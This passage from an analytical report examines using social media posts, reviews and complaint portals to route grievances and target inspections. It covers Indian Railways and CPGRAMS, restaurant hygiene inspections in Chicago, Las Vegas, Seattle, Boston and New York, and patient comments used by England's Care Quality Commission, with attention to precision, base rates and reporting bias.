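If the test tweets had the same mix as the labelled ones, a program that labelled every tweet as not a complaint would have been right 64.9% of the time. The best sentiment list improved on that by less than four percentage points. Writing in capitals was a better sign of a complaint than negative words were.

### What current models change, and what they don't

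A language model can do most of Rawat and Kaushik's steps with one instruction. *Transit Pulse* (2024) describes such a system for posts about Toronto's public transport, which returns the station, the sentiment, any sarcasm and a summary of the problem. The researchers gave the model reference material on the network to help it recognise station names. When people labelled which tweets described a problem, the negative tweets split almost evenly between "problem" and "no problem". The tweets the model labelled negative matched its own problem category much better, which the researchers count in its favour. But a model that labels both tone and problem may just be consistent with itself, so the human labels are the better test.

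Newer systems can also ask for missing details. In May 2026 the Indian government added a chatbot called Samadhan Didi to CPGRAMS, its general complaint portal. Citizens can speak or type in several Indian languages, and the chatbot asks questions until it can choose a department, according to the portal's monthly report on the states (CPGRAMS, 2026). Sorting these complaints is much easier than sorting public posts, since nearly everyone who opens the chatbot has a complaint and can supply missing details.

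Choosing the right railway division is harder, because the answer often isn't in the text. Mehta (2026), in *RailMadad Set For Major Revamp*, reports on a September meeting between the Railway Board, its regional zones and its software centre. Officials from the south said that complaints about dry taps sometimes went to the train's home depot, when the fault lay with the last place where staff should have filled the tanks. Passengers can't know where that was, so software can't work it out from their complaints and would need the train's watering schedule.

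Officials from the east also reported that some control offices changed the category of complaints from "Water Availability" to "Coach Maintenance", which delayed the repair and hid the cause. A classifier trained on those records would learn the same mistake, and would score well when tested against them. The railway would have to correct the categories of a sample of old complaints by hand, using maintenance records, before training or testing a routing system.

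### When one post in a hundred is actionable

About 46% of the tweets addressed to the ministry in 2017 were complaints. If the railway instead searched all public posts that mention trains, it would also collect holiday photographs, film clips and political arguments, and actionable complaints might make up only 1%. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts. Out of 100,000 posts, 1,000 are actionable:

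correctly flagged = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

wrongly flagged = 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950

precision = 900 / (900 + 4,950) = 15.4%

The classifier makes few mistakes per post, but for every complaint there are 99 other posts that it could wrongly flag. The next table applies the same error rates to sets of posts with different shares of complaints.

| Share of complaints sought | Found in 100,000 posts | False alarms | Precision |
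|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 35%, as in the labelled tweets of Anand and colleagues | 31,500 | 3,250 | 91% |
| 46%, as in mentions of the ministry in 2017 | 41,538 | 2,692 | 94% |

Asking passengers to tag an official account therefore improves precision more cheaply than most improvements to the software would.

If staff need a minute to read each flagged post, they will spend 97.5 hours on the 5,850 flags in the 1% case, including 82.5 hours on false alarms. Reading all 100,000 posts would take 1,667 hours, so the classifier still saves most of that time. If an agent instead spends five minutes on each flag, messaging the writer and looking up the train, the total rises to 487.5 hours, including 412.5 hours on false alarms.

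A second check can remove many false alarms before an agent reads the posts. If a language model reviews the 5,850 flagged posts, keeping 90% of the real complaints and rejecting 90% of the rest, 810 complaints and 495 false alarms remain. Precision is then 62%, and the agents' work drops to about 109 hours. The check also loses another 90 complaints, so the two stages together miss 190 of the original 1,000. If the model tends to misread the same posts as the first classifier and rejects only half of the false alarms, precision reaches just 25%. A different kind of check, such as whether the post contains a train number or the writer answers a message, is less likely to repeat the first classifier's mistakes.

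Missed complaints are also hard to count. After the first stage, the 94,150 unflagged posts contain 100 actionable ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. The railway could check with less work by taking faults that passengers had reported by phone, searching for posts about the same coach at the same time, and counting how many the software had flagged.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a missed complaint would do. Staff can reasonably read many false alarms about violence to avoid missing one real attack, but not to avoid missing one complaint about a dirty blanket. Agarwal and Sureka, in *Investigating the role of twitter in E-Governance*, separate complaints meant to spread awareness from those that seek immediate action. *Automatic Classification of Railway Complaints using Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sorting tweets by urgency with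 four standard classifiers. Urgency matters because security was the most common subject of complaints in 2024–25, according to NDTV, with more than 750,000 complaints, 64% more than the year before.

### Serving the people who post

In 2017 The Hindu noted that only a small segment of train travellers used social media. A member of India's upper house had already asked the government whether it treated complaints made elsewhere with equal urgency (Rajya Sabha, 2016). Combining every channel in RailMadad should help passengers who complain, though not those who don't, since a division now receives all complaints through one system.

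A railway can't tell from complaint counts alone where passengers are failing to report faults. If one line produces half as many complaints as another, its trains may be in better condition or its passengers may be less likely to report a fault. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) found a way to separate these explanations, using requests to New York's parks department about street tree problems, such as a broken branch hanging over a pavement.

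Their method relies on several people reporting the same tree. Once the first report arrives, the city knows that the problem exists, and the speed at which further reports arrive shows how readily people there report such things. Suppose that reports about a given problem arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* per day. For each problem *i*, count the repeat reports *M*ᵢ between the first report, at time *s*ᵢ, and the time *e*ᵢ when an inspector arrives or a fixed limit runs out. The estimate is

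*λ* = (sum of all *M*ᵢ) / (sum of all *e*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ),

and the average wait between a problem occurring and its first report is 1/*λ*.

In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have ten reported trees that wait five days for an inspector, which gives 50 days of observation per neighbourhood. Residents of the first send 25 repeat reports, so the reporting rate *λ* is 0.5 a day and a broken branch hangs for an average of two days before anyone reports it. Residents of the second send 10, so *λ* is 0.2 a day and the average wait is five days. The count must exclude each tree's first report because every tree on the city's list has one by definition, and including it would make both neighbourhoods look quicker to report than they are.

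Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version, which also accounts for the kind of problem and the risk it poses, to 223,416 requests from 2017 to 2020. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Root damage to pavements or sewers took 111 and 221 days. In some smaller areas, reports came three times as quickly as in others. Reports came faster in more densely populated areas. They also came faster where more residents were white, had degrees or earned high incomes, and these differences remained after the researchers allowed for population density. The researchers also checked their estimates against storms, when they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

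Slow reporting was only part of the inequality. Bronx residents reported the most dangerous trees quickly, but the city was slow to deal with them. Hazards of this kind took about two days to resolve in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, measured from when the problem arose. Liu and colleagues suggest that the city prioritize problems that have probably existed longest, rather than those reported earliest, and send inspectors to areas where people report less. The parks department was considering these changes.

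Later research supports this. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes work by Agostini, Pierson and Garg that combined 9.6 million New York reports with a million inspection ratings and found that higher-income neighbourhoods report problems at higher rates. *Scaling the Queue* also acknowledges a weakness in its own fairness measure, which compares how many complaints the city escalates with how many each area makes. A city could answer the same share of complaints everywhere and still neglect an area where few people complain.

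The method could in principle work for trains, where dozens of passengers share a broken toilet. But passengers in one coach talk to each other, and one may decide not to complain because another already has. Liu and colleagues warn that their method doesn't easily handle problems where this happens. The method also needs records of repeat reports, and the RailMadad changes that Mehta describes include controls on duplicate grievances. If the railway deletes duplicates to save staff time, it will lose the information needed to find out who reports less. It could instead merge them into one case and keep the time of each report.

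Inspections and surveys avoid the problem because they don't depend on anyone complaining. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national auditor, surveyed 2,426 passengers on 96 trains. According to NDTV's *40% Passengers Unhappy With Toilet Hygiene On Long-Distance Trains*, the CAG found better toilets in air-conditioned coaches than in the cheaper ones. If passengers in the cheaper coaches are also less likely to post, a cleaning schedule based on posts would send staff to the cleaner toilets.

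### Closed complaints and solved problems

Railway officials often report how fast they close complaints. In The Statesman's *ECoR’s helpline portal excels in grievance redressal*, officials of the East Coast zone say they close complaints in 26 minutes on average, down from 72 a year earlier. Staff can fix some problems in that time, such as a stopped fan, but they can also close a complaint without doing anything, and the average would improve either way.

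In a 2019 letter, the Railway Board listed complaints that staff had closed without resolving, beside the angry tweets that followed. One passenger, who had asked for police because intruders were attacking people in the coach, wrote, "I got reply but no rescue reached." Another complained about filthy station toilets, and staff closed the case within 15 minutes. The Board told staff to close a complaint only after dealing with it, and to send an interim reply if a repair would take time.

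The railway later required passengers to confirm the repair with a one-time code or a link, which created the opposite error. Punjabi Jagran (2026), a Punjabi-language newspaper, reports that most passengers hesitated to give a code to an unknown employee for fear of fraud, so complaints could appear open for weeks after staff had fixed the problem. The railway is now dropping the code. The closure figures will look better, but passengers will lose the chance to dispute them.

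Passengers' ratings are better evidence than closing times, but most people don't leave one. The Week's *Railway asks zones to firm up grievance redressal mechanism* (2026) reports 8,758 complaints about bedding in September 2025 and 3,628 ratings, a response rate of 41%. By November complaints had risen to 13,196 and the response rate had fallen to 35%. The East Coast officials reported that 78% of their ratings were "excellent" or "satisfactory". If only 35% of their complainants had responded, the share who were satisfied could be anywhere from 27% to 92%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. The ratings may also be unreliable, since the auditor's findings on trains included manipulation of passenger feedback, according to Telangana Today's *Railway Board seeks zonal replies on CAG’s sanitation audit findings* (2026).

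The auditor, a more independent source, found that staff dealt with about 89% of complaints about dirty toilets on time, but more than 40% of the passengers surveyed were unhappy with toilet hygiene. These findings can both be true because most passengers never complain, and a toilet cleaned after a complaint may soon be dirty again. Delays were more common for complaints about missing water. Deccan Herald reports that in 2022–23 the railway took too long to deal with 33,937 of 100,280 such complaints, about a third.

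Falling complaint numbers don't prove improvement. Complaints about stations fell by 21% between 2023–24 and 2024–25, but about two thirds of that drop came from fewer complaints about ticketing for unreserved seats. *C&AG Audit report on Railways Presented in Parliament* (2026) found that 458 of 512 inspected stations lacked at least one minimum amenity, such as drinking water, seating or toilets. Railway data from February 2025 showed that the shortages persisted. The audit also found "high and rising passenger dissatisfaction with complaint resolution".

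Managers have a reason to want fewer complaints. In *Rising trend of passenger complaints on Rail Madad portal* (2022), the Railway Board called the increase a cause for concern and asked for a "significant reduction". Managers can reduce complaints by fixing more problems, such as broken taps, or by making it harder to complain.

### The national portal

Complaints to CPGRAMS have grown from about 200,000 a year to nearly 2.5 million since the present government took office in 2014. Jitendra Singh, the minister responsible for the system, attributes this to the government's prompt responses, according to *AI-HI Hybrid Model for Grievance Redressal* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. Easier access or worse services could also account for much of the growth. ThePrint reports 1,520,576 complaints between 1 January and 15 July 2026, a pace of about 2.8 million a year. It says central ministries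 took an average of 13 days to deal with them.

Average closing times cover only the complaints that officials have closed. In the first five months of 2026, the state of Nagaland closed seven of its 1,383 complaints, and its average closing time of two days was among the shortest in the country.

CPGRAMS also runs a call centre that asks people what happened, which makes its figures on resolution more useful than the railway's. PIB, the government's press office, says the calls cover grievances that have already been resolved. In May 2026 the centre collected 32,283 responses about complaints to state governments. Only 13,799 of them, or 43%, counted as resolved, and 8,977 of those people were satisfied. The monthly report highlights a satisfaction rate of 65%, which leaves out everyone whose complaint was not resolved. Satisfied people made up 28% of all responses. The states' backlog had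 grown by 24% since December, to 213,190 cases.

In June 2026 Singh announced a "hybrid model" that combines AI with human handling. He said the government had first focused on closing complaints and had closed a high share of them, but that people often remained dissatisfied. He also wants to use repeated complaints from different parts of the country to find faulty rules. A language model could group complaints about the same rule even when people describe it in different words and languages, and an official with the authority to change the rule could then solve thousands of cases at once. This would still miss groups who rarely complain.

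ANI's report doesn't explain which decisions people would make and which the software would. Faster sorting alone is unlikely to satisfy someone whose pension or repair depends on an office that lacks money or staff. The call centre's figures can help judge the plan, because the satisfied share of all responses from the states barely moved before the plan began, from 27% in January to 28% in May. If human handling makes the difference Singh expects, that share should rise, as long as the call centre keeps choosing whom to call in the same way.

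## Restaurant reviews and food safety inspections in US cities

Complaints about restaurants are easier to test than complaints to Indian Railways, where usually nobody independent checks the coach after a complaint is closed. A health inspector visits the restaurant, works through a standard list and records every violation, so researchers can compare what inspectors find on visits prompted by posts with what they find on other visits. Several US cities tried this from 2013 onwards. The results looked good at first, but much less so once researchers compared the posts with records that health departments already had.

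### Foodborne Chicago

In March 2013 the Chicago Department of Public Health and local partners launched Foodborne Chicago, which searched Twitter for posts from the area containing "food poisoning". Harris, Mansour and colleagues describe its first ten months in *Health Department Use of Social Media to Identify Foodborne Illness*. A classifier sorted the posts, and staff read them for signs that someone had fallen ill after eating out. When one person wrote, "Guess who's got food poisoning? This girl!", staff replied with sympathy and a link to a web form for reporting the restaurant. Completed forms went straight into 311, the city's system for non-emergency requests.

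That post doesn't name a restaurant, so it isn't an actionable complaint. The form can make it one by asking for the missing details, much as Indian Railways asks passengers for a booking number. Staff still had to read many posts to find specific cases, which made up only 270 (12%) of the 2,241 posts containing "food poisoning".

The programme received 193 forms but could trace only 30 to a reply on Twitter. The rest may have come from people who saw a reply and filled in the form later, or from people who found the website on their own. Monitoring Twitter therefore produced between 30 and 193 complaints.

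Inspectors made unannounced visits to 133 of the 179 reported restaurants. Harris and colleagues compared these visits with 1,808 that followed complaints made in other ways.

| Result of inspection | Foodborne Chicago | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 91.7% | 91.8% |
| At least one critical violation (immediate hazard) | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| At least one serious violation (potential hazard) | 21.8% | 27.8% |
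| Food kept at unsafe temperatures | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| Poor control of rodents and insects (serious) | 6.0% | 14.3% |
| Passed with conditions | 24.8% | 14.2% |
| Failed | 15.8% | 25.8% |

The two groups had similar rates of violations, but their failure rates differed by ten percentage points, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. Harris and colleagues nonetheless conclude that both rates were similar. The kinds of violation may explain part of the gap. A cook can throw out lukewarm chicken during an inspection, but can't get rid of rats that quickly. People who complain of food poisoning have felt the effects of badly stored food, whereas someone who calls 311 may have seen a rat.

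St. Louis tried a similar system. According to *Using Twitter to Identify and Respond to Food Poisoning*, replying to tweets brought in more reports than several of the city's existing channels, and inspectors were about as likely to find violations after these reports as after others. A complaint that starts with a tweet therefore seems about as good a reason to inspect a restaurant as a phone call. Neither city compared inspections prompted by tweets with routine inspections, which make up most of an inspector's work.

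### The Las Vegas trial

The health authority for Las Vegas did make that comparison. *Deploying nEmesis* (Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues, 2017) describes software that searched for sick diners without waiting for complaints. Every day it collected about 15,900 tweets with a location from 3,600 people. If someone tweeted within 50 metres of a restaurant, the software counted them as having eaten there. It linked about 600 people a day to a restaurant and collected everything they tweeted over the next five days, even if they left the city.

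A classifier then scored each tweet by adding up weights for its words and phrases. "Nausea" added 1.09 and "threw up" 0.63, while "tired of" subtracted 0.54. A total above 1.0 counted as a sign of foodborne illness, and about 12 new tweets a day scored above it. The software ranked restaurants by how many of their customers later reported symptoms.

On a test set of 10,000 tweets, the classifier had a precision of 75% and a recall of 96%. But Sadilek and colleagues put the ratio of sick to healthy tweets at about 1 to 2,500. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary tweets would include about four sick ones, too few to yield a recall of 96%. The test set must have contained a larger share of sick tweets, so precision was probably lower in daily use.

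The trial ran from January to March 2015, and inspectors visited 142 restaurants. When the health authority chose a flagged restaurant, an inspector visited it and another matched by location, size, cuisine and permit type. The inspector gave both a routine inspection without knowing which had been flagged.

Flagged restaurants averaged 9 penalty points per inspection, compared with 6 for the others, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.019). Both averages fall within the A grade, which covers 0 to 10 points. Inspectors gave a C or worse to 11 flagged restaurants and 7 of the others. That is 57% more, though Sadilek and colleagues report a 64% improvement, and they may have divided 7 by 11. A gap of four restaurants would arise by chance more than a third of the time if both groups were equally likely to get a bad grade, so the difference in penalty points is much better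 evidence that the software worked.

Even that difference could have more than one cause. The software counted sick customers without dividing by the number of customers it had tracked, so popular restaurants would tend to rank higher even if their food was no more dangerous. Busy kitchens may also have more violations. Matching restaurants by size reduces this problem but may not remove it. A specialist chose which flagged restaurants to inspect each day, so the trial tested the software and the specialist's judgement together.

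The estimate of how much illness the software prevented is far weaker. Sadilek and colleagues treated each of the four extra restaurants with bad grades as an average outbreak, with 17.8 people ill and 1.1 in hospital, and scaled this up to more than 9,000 prevented cases a year. But a C grade doesn't mean that an outbreak occurred. The health authority normally investigates about seven foodborne illnesses during those three months, across nearly 16,000 permitted facilities. Many outbreaks go unreported, but four outbreaks among 71 flagged restaurants would still be extraordinary.

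Investigations fell to five during the trial, from 11 a year earlier and an average of 7.3 over seven years. The Southern Nevada Health District says it could not determine whether the drop was statistically significant (*Social Media Foodborne Illness Surveillance*, 2016). If the number varied randomly around 7.3, it would be five or lower about one year in four.

The trial also had benefits that don't depend on these averages. Inspectors found an employee handling food while ill and a seafood business operating without a permit. The software could flag the business because it used Google's list of restaurants instead of the authority's own.

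The Las Vegas results came from tracking people who had not contacted the health authority and presumably didn't know that software was searching their tweets for signs of illness. In Chicago, by contrast, people chose whether to fill in the form. A city that adopts the Las Vegas method has to justify collecting health information about named accounts, even if it only wants to inspect kitchens.

### The Seattle claim and its re-analysis

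Reviews on Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses, seemed a simpler source because they already name the restaurant. In 2013 researchers reported that the words in Seattle reviews could be used to identify unhygienic restaurants with more than 80% accuracy, better than using the restaurants' inspection records. Newspapers and magazines reported the finding, and Yelp's chief executive said online reviews could beat "gold standard" health measures.

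Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, tried for three months to reproduce the result. They succeeded only after the original researchers shared their code, which showed how they had chosen their data. The full collection had about 13,000 inspections of 1,756 restaurants, but the accuracy figure came from just 612: all 306 inspections with more than 50 penalty points, and 306 with none. The test left out the 63% of inspections in between, which Altenburger and Ho compare to telling straight-A students from dropouts and ignoring everyone else.

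The 306 clean inspections also came from one part of a list sorted by restaurant and cuisine. As a result, 72% of them were repeated inspections of the same restaurants, compared with an expected 12% in a random sample. The software could do well by recognising words such as "Chipotle", a restaurant chain, without learning anything about hygiene.

Altenburger and Ho replaced the 306 clean inspections with a random selection. They then tested the method on all 13,000 inspections, averaging its accuracy on clean and unhygienic restaurants so that guessing would score 50%.

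| Inspections tested | Review words | Past inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 612, with clean ones chosen at random | 69% | 71% |
| All, about 13,000 | 62% | 67% |

In the original test, the review words scored 83%. With random selection alone, they did worse than past inspections, which the health department can use for free.

Even 67% accuracy is of limited use for finding the worst restaurants, because only 2.3% of inspections had more than 50 penalty points. If software is right 67% of the time both for those inspections and for the rest, about 4.6% of the inspections it flags will have more than 50 points. This is twice the rate among all inspections, but about 19 out of 20 flags will still be wrong.

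Altenburger and Ho also predicted the full penalty score, which is closer to what a department needs. Guessing the average for every restaurant gave a typical error of 14.9 points (the square root of the mean squared error). A model using cuisine, postcode and past inspections reduced the error to 13.6 points, and adding review text did not reduce it further.

Current language models might find more in the same reviews, because they could pick out a single account of raw chicken. Altenburger and Ho used older methods and had to merge all the reviews written between two inspections into one text. Anyone who wants to add reviews to an inspection record now has to show that they help, though these results don't prove that reviews are useless.

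### Complaints about Asian restaurants

Reviews can also misdirect inspectors in a consistent pattern. The same two researchers report in Food Safety News (2019) that they matched the Seattle inspections with Yelp reviews, and more than 77,000 New York inspections with food poisoning complaints made to 311. They found that Asian restaurants drew more complaints than other restaurants with the same inspection score.

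Uncertainty and prejudice may lead Yelp reviewers to accuse Asian restaurants of food poisoning disproportionately often. Foodborne illness often takes days to develop, but people tend to blame their last meal. Without a laboratory test, they can hardly know which meal made them sick, so they may blame a restaurant they already considered dirty. One Yelp reviewer wrote, "I expect all restaurants in Chinatown to be dirty." Of 100 Yelp accusations of food poisoning in Los Angeles that a journalist counted for Slate's *Ethnic Restaurants and Food Poisoning* (2014), 44 were against Asian restaurants. This count illustrates the pattern but can't establish it without the share of the city's restaurants that are Asian.

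Equal inspection scores mean equal hygiene only if inspectors are equally strict with everyone. Ho (2017), in *Equity in the Bureaucracy*, found that inspectors in the Seattle area differ in how strictly they treat Asian restaurants in particular. If inspectors were more lenient with these restaurants on average, some of the extra complaints about them could reflect real problems. The two researchers answer that diners see only the dining room, while most risks are in the kitchen. Prejudice seems the more likely explanation for the extra complaints, but inspection scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

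A city might hope to remove the bias with statistics. The researchers tested a method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011. A simple version predicts a restaurant's penalty score as

score = *a* + *b* × complaints + *c* × Asian,

where "Asian" is 1 for Asian restaurants and 0 for others. Including this term in training keeps the effect of ethnicity separate from the other weights. When the city later ranks restaurants, it gives every restaurant the same value for "Asian", such as the citywide average, so that ethnicity no longer affects the ranking directly.

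This correction works poorly when the groups differ too much in their other characteristics. Suppose that "dim sum" appears almost only in reviews of Chinese restaurants. The corrected prediction for such a restaurant depends on how a non-Asian restaurant with many mentions of dim sum would score. The training data contain hardly any restaurants like that, so the model has to extrapolate, and its answer depends on its mathematical form instead of evidence. Flexible machine-learning methods make this worse because they can learn a separate pattern for each group.

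The correction also doesn't remove bias in the complaints themselves. Suppose an Asian restaurant gets three complaints for every two about an equally clean restaurant of another kind. Giving both restaurants the same value for "Asian" doesn't change the number of complaints, so the Asian restaurant still ranks higher. To remove that bias, the city would have to give less weight to complaints about Asian restaurants, which means treating restaurants differently by ethnicity.

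Ho found that using social media to target inspections would shift them away from areas with more minority residents, immigrants and people with less education, because fewer people there post reviews. New York's reports of dangerous trees had a similar gap. A city that followed reviews could therefore inspect Asian restaurants too often in areas where many people use Yelp and neglect all kinds of restaurants elsewhere.

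### Inspectors and algorithms in Boston

In early 2016 Boston tested how much reviews add when a city already uses its own records. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their area by their own judgement, a simple rule ranked them by average number of violations at past inspections, and a more complex algorithm used past violations and Yelp data. The Yelp data included ratings, the number of reviews, prices and opening hours, but apparently not the text of reviews.

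For each of four periods, inspectors received a list that mixed the top 15 restaurants from each method in random order. The researchers then added up the violations, counting minor violations as 1, critical violations as 2 and those likely to cause illness as 5.

| Source of the ranking | Weighted violations per inspection | Share of top-ranked restaurants inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' judgement | 8.19 | 61% |
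| Past violations | 12.21 | 32% |
| Past violations and Yelp data | 12.70 | 31% |

The simple rule beat the inspectors' judgement by 49%. Adding Yelp data improved the result by only another 4%, or about half a minor violation per inspection, which could be due to chance. Glaeser and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to rule out a meaningful difference between the simple rule and the algorithm that used Yelp data.

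Whether inspectors followed the rankings mattered much more than whether the rankings used Yelp data. For every 100 restaurants on the simple rule's list, inspectors visited 32 and found violations worth about 391 points. Adding Yelp data raised this to 394. Inspectors visited 61 of every 100 restaurants on their own list. If they had visited the simple rule's list at the same rate, they would have found about 745 points, assuming the unvisited restaurants were as bad as the visited ones.

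The algorithms may have looked better than they were, because inspectors could choose which restaurants to visit. If they used their local knowledge to pick the worst ones from the algorithms' lists, they would have found more violations than the rankings alone would explain. Glaeser and colleagues checked that the visited restaurants had similar positions in the rankings, but a restaurant's position doesn't reflect what an inspector knows about its kitchen.

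Inspectors may also have had good reasons to ignore a ranking, such as treating restaurants fairly. Both algorithms prioritised restaurants with ethnic cuisine more than the inspectors did. The simple rule may therefore still be biased, since past violations partly reflect how strict past inspectors were. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, the published version of the study by Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, concludes that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to pursue other goals, but did not substantially improve on them overall.

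Yelp helped fund the study, one of the researchers had worked for the company, and another had consulted for it. These ties could have biased the study in Yelp's favor, so the finding that its data added little is more credible.

### What became of the programmes

It is unclear whether any of these cities still uses posts or reviews to choose restaurants in 2026. In 2014 Chicago was helping Boston and New York adapt its software, which anyone could download. In October 2016 the Southern Nevada Health District listed a full launch among its next steps, supported by an agreement with the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The district's method needed a constant supply of tweets with locations, so it would have been vulnerable when Twitter ended the free access that Flanders also relied on.

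### What diners can notice

A total inspection score mixes violations that customers can notice with ones they can't, so predicting it may be the wrong test of reviews. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) separates the two, using New York inspections from 2010 to 2016. The researchers tried to predict each of the 20 most common violations from reviews written in the three months before an inspection, then measured how much the reviews improved on the letter grade displayed at the restaurant's door.

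Their measure, AUC, uses pairs of inspections in which one found cockroaches and the other didn't. It is the share of pairs in which the software gives the higher risk to the restaurant with cockroaches, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Violation | Gain in AUC from reviews |
|---|---|
| Hot food not kept hot enough | 0.13 |
| Contaminated food | 0.10 |
| Live cockroaches | 0.08 |
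| Cold food not kept cold enough | 0.07 |
| Supervisor without a food safety certificate | 0.07 |
| Unsuitable surfaces that don't touch food | 0.02 |

The words behind these predictions often fit the violation. "Roach" and "filth" appeared more often in negative reviews before inspectors found cockroaches, as did "poison" and "nauseous" before they found food at unsafe temperatures. But the words linked to unsuitable surfaces, such as "incompetent" and "disrespect", were general abuse.

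Diners can't see whether a supervisor has the certificate, but some words in reviews still predicted its absence, including "driver", "delivery", "phone" and "Groupon", the discount website. The software had probably learned which kinds of business tend to lack certificates. That might help inspectors choose which restaurants to visit, but it isn't evidence that customers noticed anything.

Even the best predictions were weak, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.68. Inconsistent inspections may be part of the reason. Only 41% of restaurants with an A grade earned another A at their next initial inspection, and scores clustered suspiciously at 13 points, the worst score that still earns an A. The inspector's identity explained more of the variation in scores than the restaurant's characteristics did. The researchers therefore predicted individual violations, which inspectors seem to adjust less than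 total scores. Many restaurants also had no reviews at all, and even in 2016, about 40% of inspections had none from the previous three months.

A better language model could tell a complaint about cold soup from one about spoiled soup, but it couldn't detect problems the reviewer never saw. Diners may notice a cockroach or fall ill, but they rarely learn how a kitchen stores pesticides or whether the cook washes their hands. Hospital patients have a similar problem, which is one reason researchers in England compared patients' ratings with inspections. A health department could use reviews to decide where to look for pests and badly stored food, as long as it keeps inspecting restaurants that nobody reviews.

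Reviews may become less useful to inspectors if restaurants respond to them. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* estimates that having recent reviews made restaurants 1.2 percentage points less likely to commit the violations that reviews predict best, a drop of about 7%. The statistical method behind this estimate is meant to rule out the possibility that cleaner restaurants attract more reviews. A direct comparison with the strictest controls found an effect of only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. If the larger estimate is right, restaurants with many reviews will tend to fix what their customers notice, and a larger share of their remaining violations will be ones that only an inspector can find.

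## Patient comments and hospital inspections in England

Patients often spend days in the hospital they are judging, so they can see more of it than diners see of a restaurant's kitchen. Their comments could help the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and rates health and social care in England but can't visit every hospital often. It regulates more than 30,000 providers, and in 2017 it expected to lose 13% of its budget by 2019. The law also requires it to set priorities by risk, so it has to guess which hospitals are bad before it inspects them.

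For years, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) was bad at judging which hospitals to inspect first. Its first tool combined hundreds of statistics, and its second used about 150, updated every five months. The second tool's predictions were wrong more often than right, according to *Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2017). Patient surveys ask everyone the same questions but take a long time. CQC's *Adult inpatient survey 2025* covers people who were in hospital in November 2025, and its results came out in late August 2026. Griffiths and Leaver, of the London School of Economics, tested whether online comments could help CQC decide sooner where to inspect first.

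### One score from three sources

NHS Choices was a government website where patients described their care and rated how likely they were to recommend the hospital, from one to five stars. It also carried comments from a similar site, Patient Opinion. Facebook reviews also used a five-star scale, but tweets had no ratings and most were not about care.

| | NHS Choices | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
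| Data from | January 2013 | January 2013 | February 2016 |
| Comments collected by March 2017 | 76,493 | 69,427 | 1,303,085 |
| Comments used | 76,493 | 69,427 | 20,914 |
| Rated hospitals with a page or account | 245 | 204 | 13 |
| Average stars | 3.85 | 4.13 | 4.28 |

The researchers removed retweets and the hospitals' own tweets, then labelled about 23,000 of the rest by hand. They used these to train a classifier to keep only comments about care written by patients, friends and family. Standard word lists did not work for measuring the tone of these tweets, so the researchers used a second model to assign the star ratings. On comments with a known rating, the model's rating was correct 79% of the time and within one star 91%.

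The classifier that selected the tweets had an F1 score of 0.97, which is probably too high. Only 9% of the tweets that both researchers labelled were about care, so they added extra examples of care tweets, apparently before setting aside a quarter of the data for testing. If so, near-copies of the same tweet could appear in both the training and test data. If half the test tweets were about care and the classifier misclassified 3% of each half, then among ordinary tweets, of which about 9% are about care, only about 76% of those it selected would be about care.

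For each inspection, Griffiths and Leaver averaged the star scores of all comments from the 90 days before it began. A shorter period would have let a few comments move the average too much, and a longer one would have hidden recent changes. They dropped 87 of the 543 inspection ratings, about one in six, because fewer than ten comments were available.

The average gives every comment equal weight, whatever its source. Suppose two hospitals receive typical ratings on each site. One gets 80 comments on NHS Choices and 20 on Facebook, while the other gets 20 on NHS Choices and 80 on Facebook. The first scores 3.91 and the second 4.07, although their patients are equally satisfied.

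Tweets could have affected very few of the hospital scores, because only 13 hospitals had their own account and most of the inspections took place before 2016. The hospital result therefore comes almost entirely from two sites where people chose to review their care and gave the star ratings themselves.

### How well the score found poor hospitals

CQC rates hospitals Inadequate, Requires improvement, Good or Outstanding. By March 2017 it had visited every NHS hospital under its new inspection system, so the researchers could check the score even for hospitals that nobody suspected. They fitted an equation to the hospital ratings:

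chance of Inadequate = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.89 − 1.04 × score)).

For a score of 3, the inner bracket is −1.23 and the chance is 23%. Similar equations for the other ratings give the rest of this table.

| Average stars | Inadequate | Requires improvement | Good | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 23% | 69% | 9% | under 1% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 68% | 16% | 1% |
| 4.0 | 9% | 61% | 28% | 2% |
| 4.5 | 6% | 47% | 42% | 5% |

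Griffiths and Leaver then asked what would have happened if CQC had inspected only the 80 lowest-scoring hospitals out of 262. Inspectors had given 70 of these one of the two lower ratings, a precision of 87.5%. Choosing 80 at random would have found about 58, because 72% of all the hospitals had a lower rating. Choosing by score therefore found about 12 more than chance, a little over half of the 22 more that a perfect tool would have found.

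The score did less well on the hospitals that matter most. Of the 30 Inadequate ones, 14 were among the 80, and the other 16 would have been inspected later. Choosing 80 hospitals at random would find about nine of the 30 on average, and 14 or more only about 4% of the time, so the score probably does carry some information about the worst hospitals.

CQC would also choose among hospitals at a single moment, whereas this ranking mixes scores from more than three years. Chance is also an easy standard to beat, and the study didn't test whether comments improve on what CQC already knows, such as a hospital's type or last rating, even though past inspections did better than reviews at identifying Seattle's dirtiest restaurants. If specialist hospitals receive both kinder comments and better ratings, for example, part of the score's success would come from hospital type, which CQC already knows.

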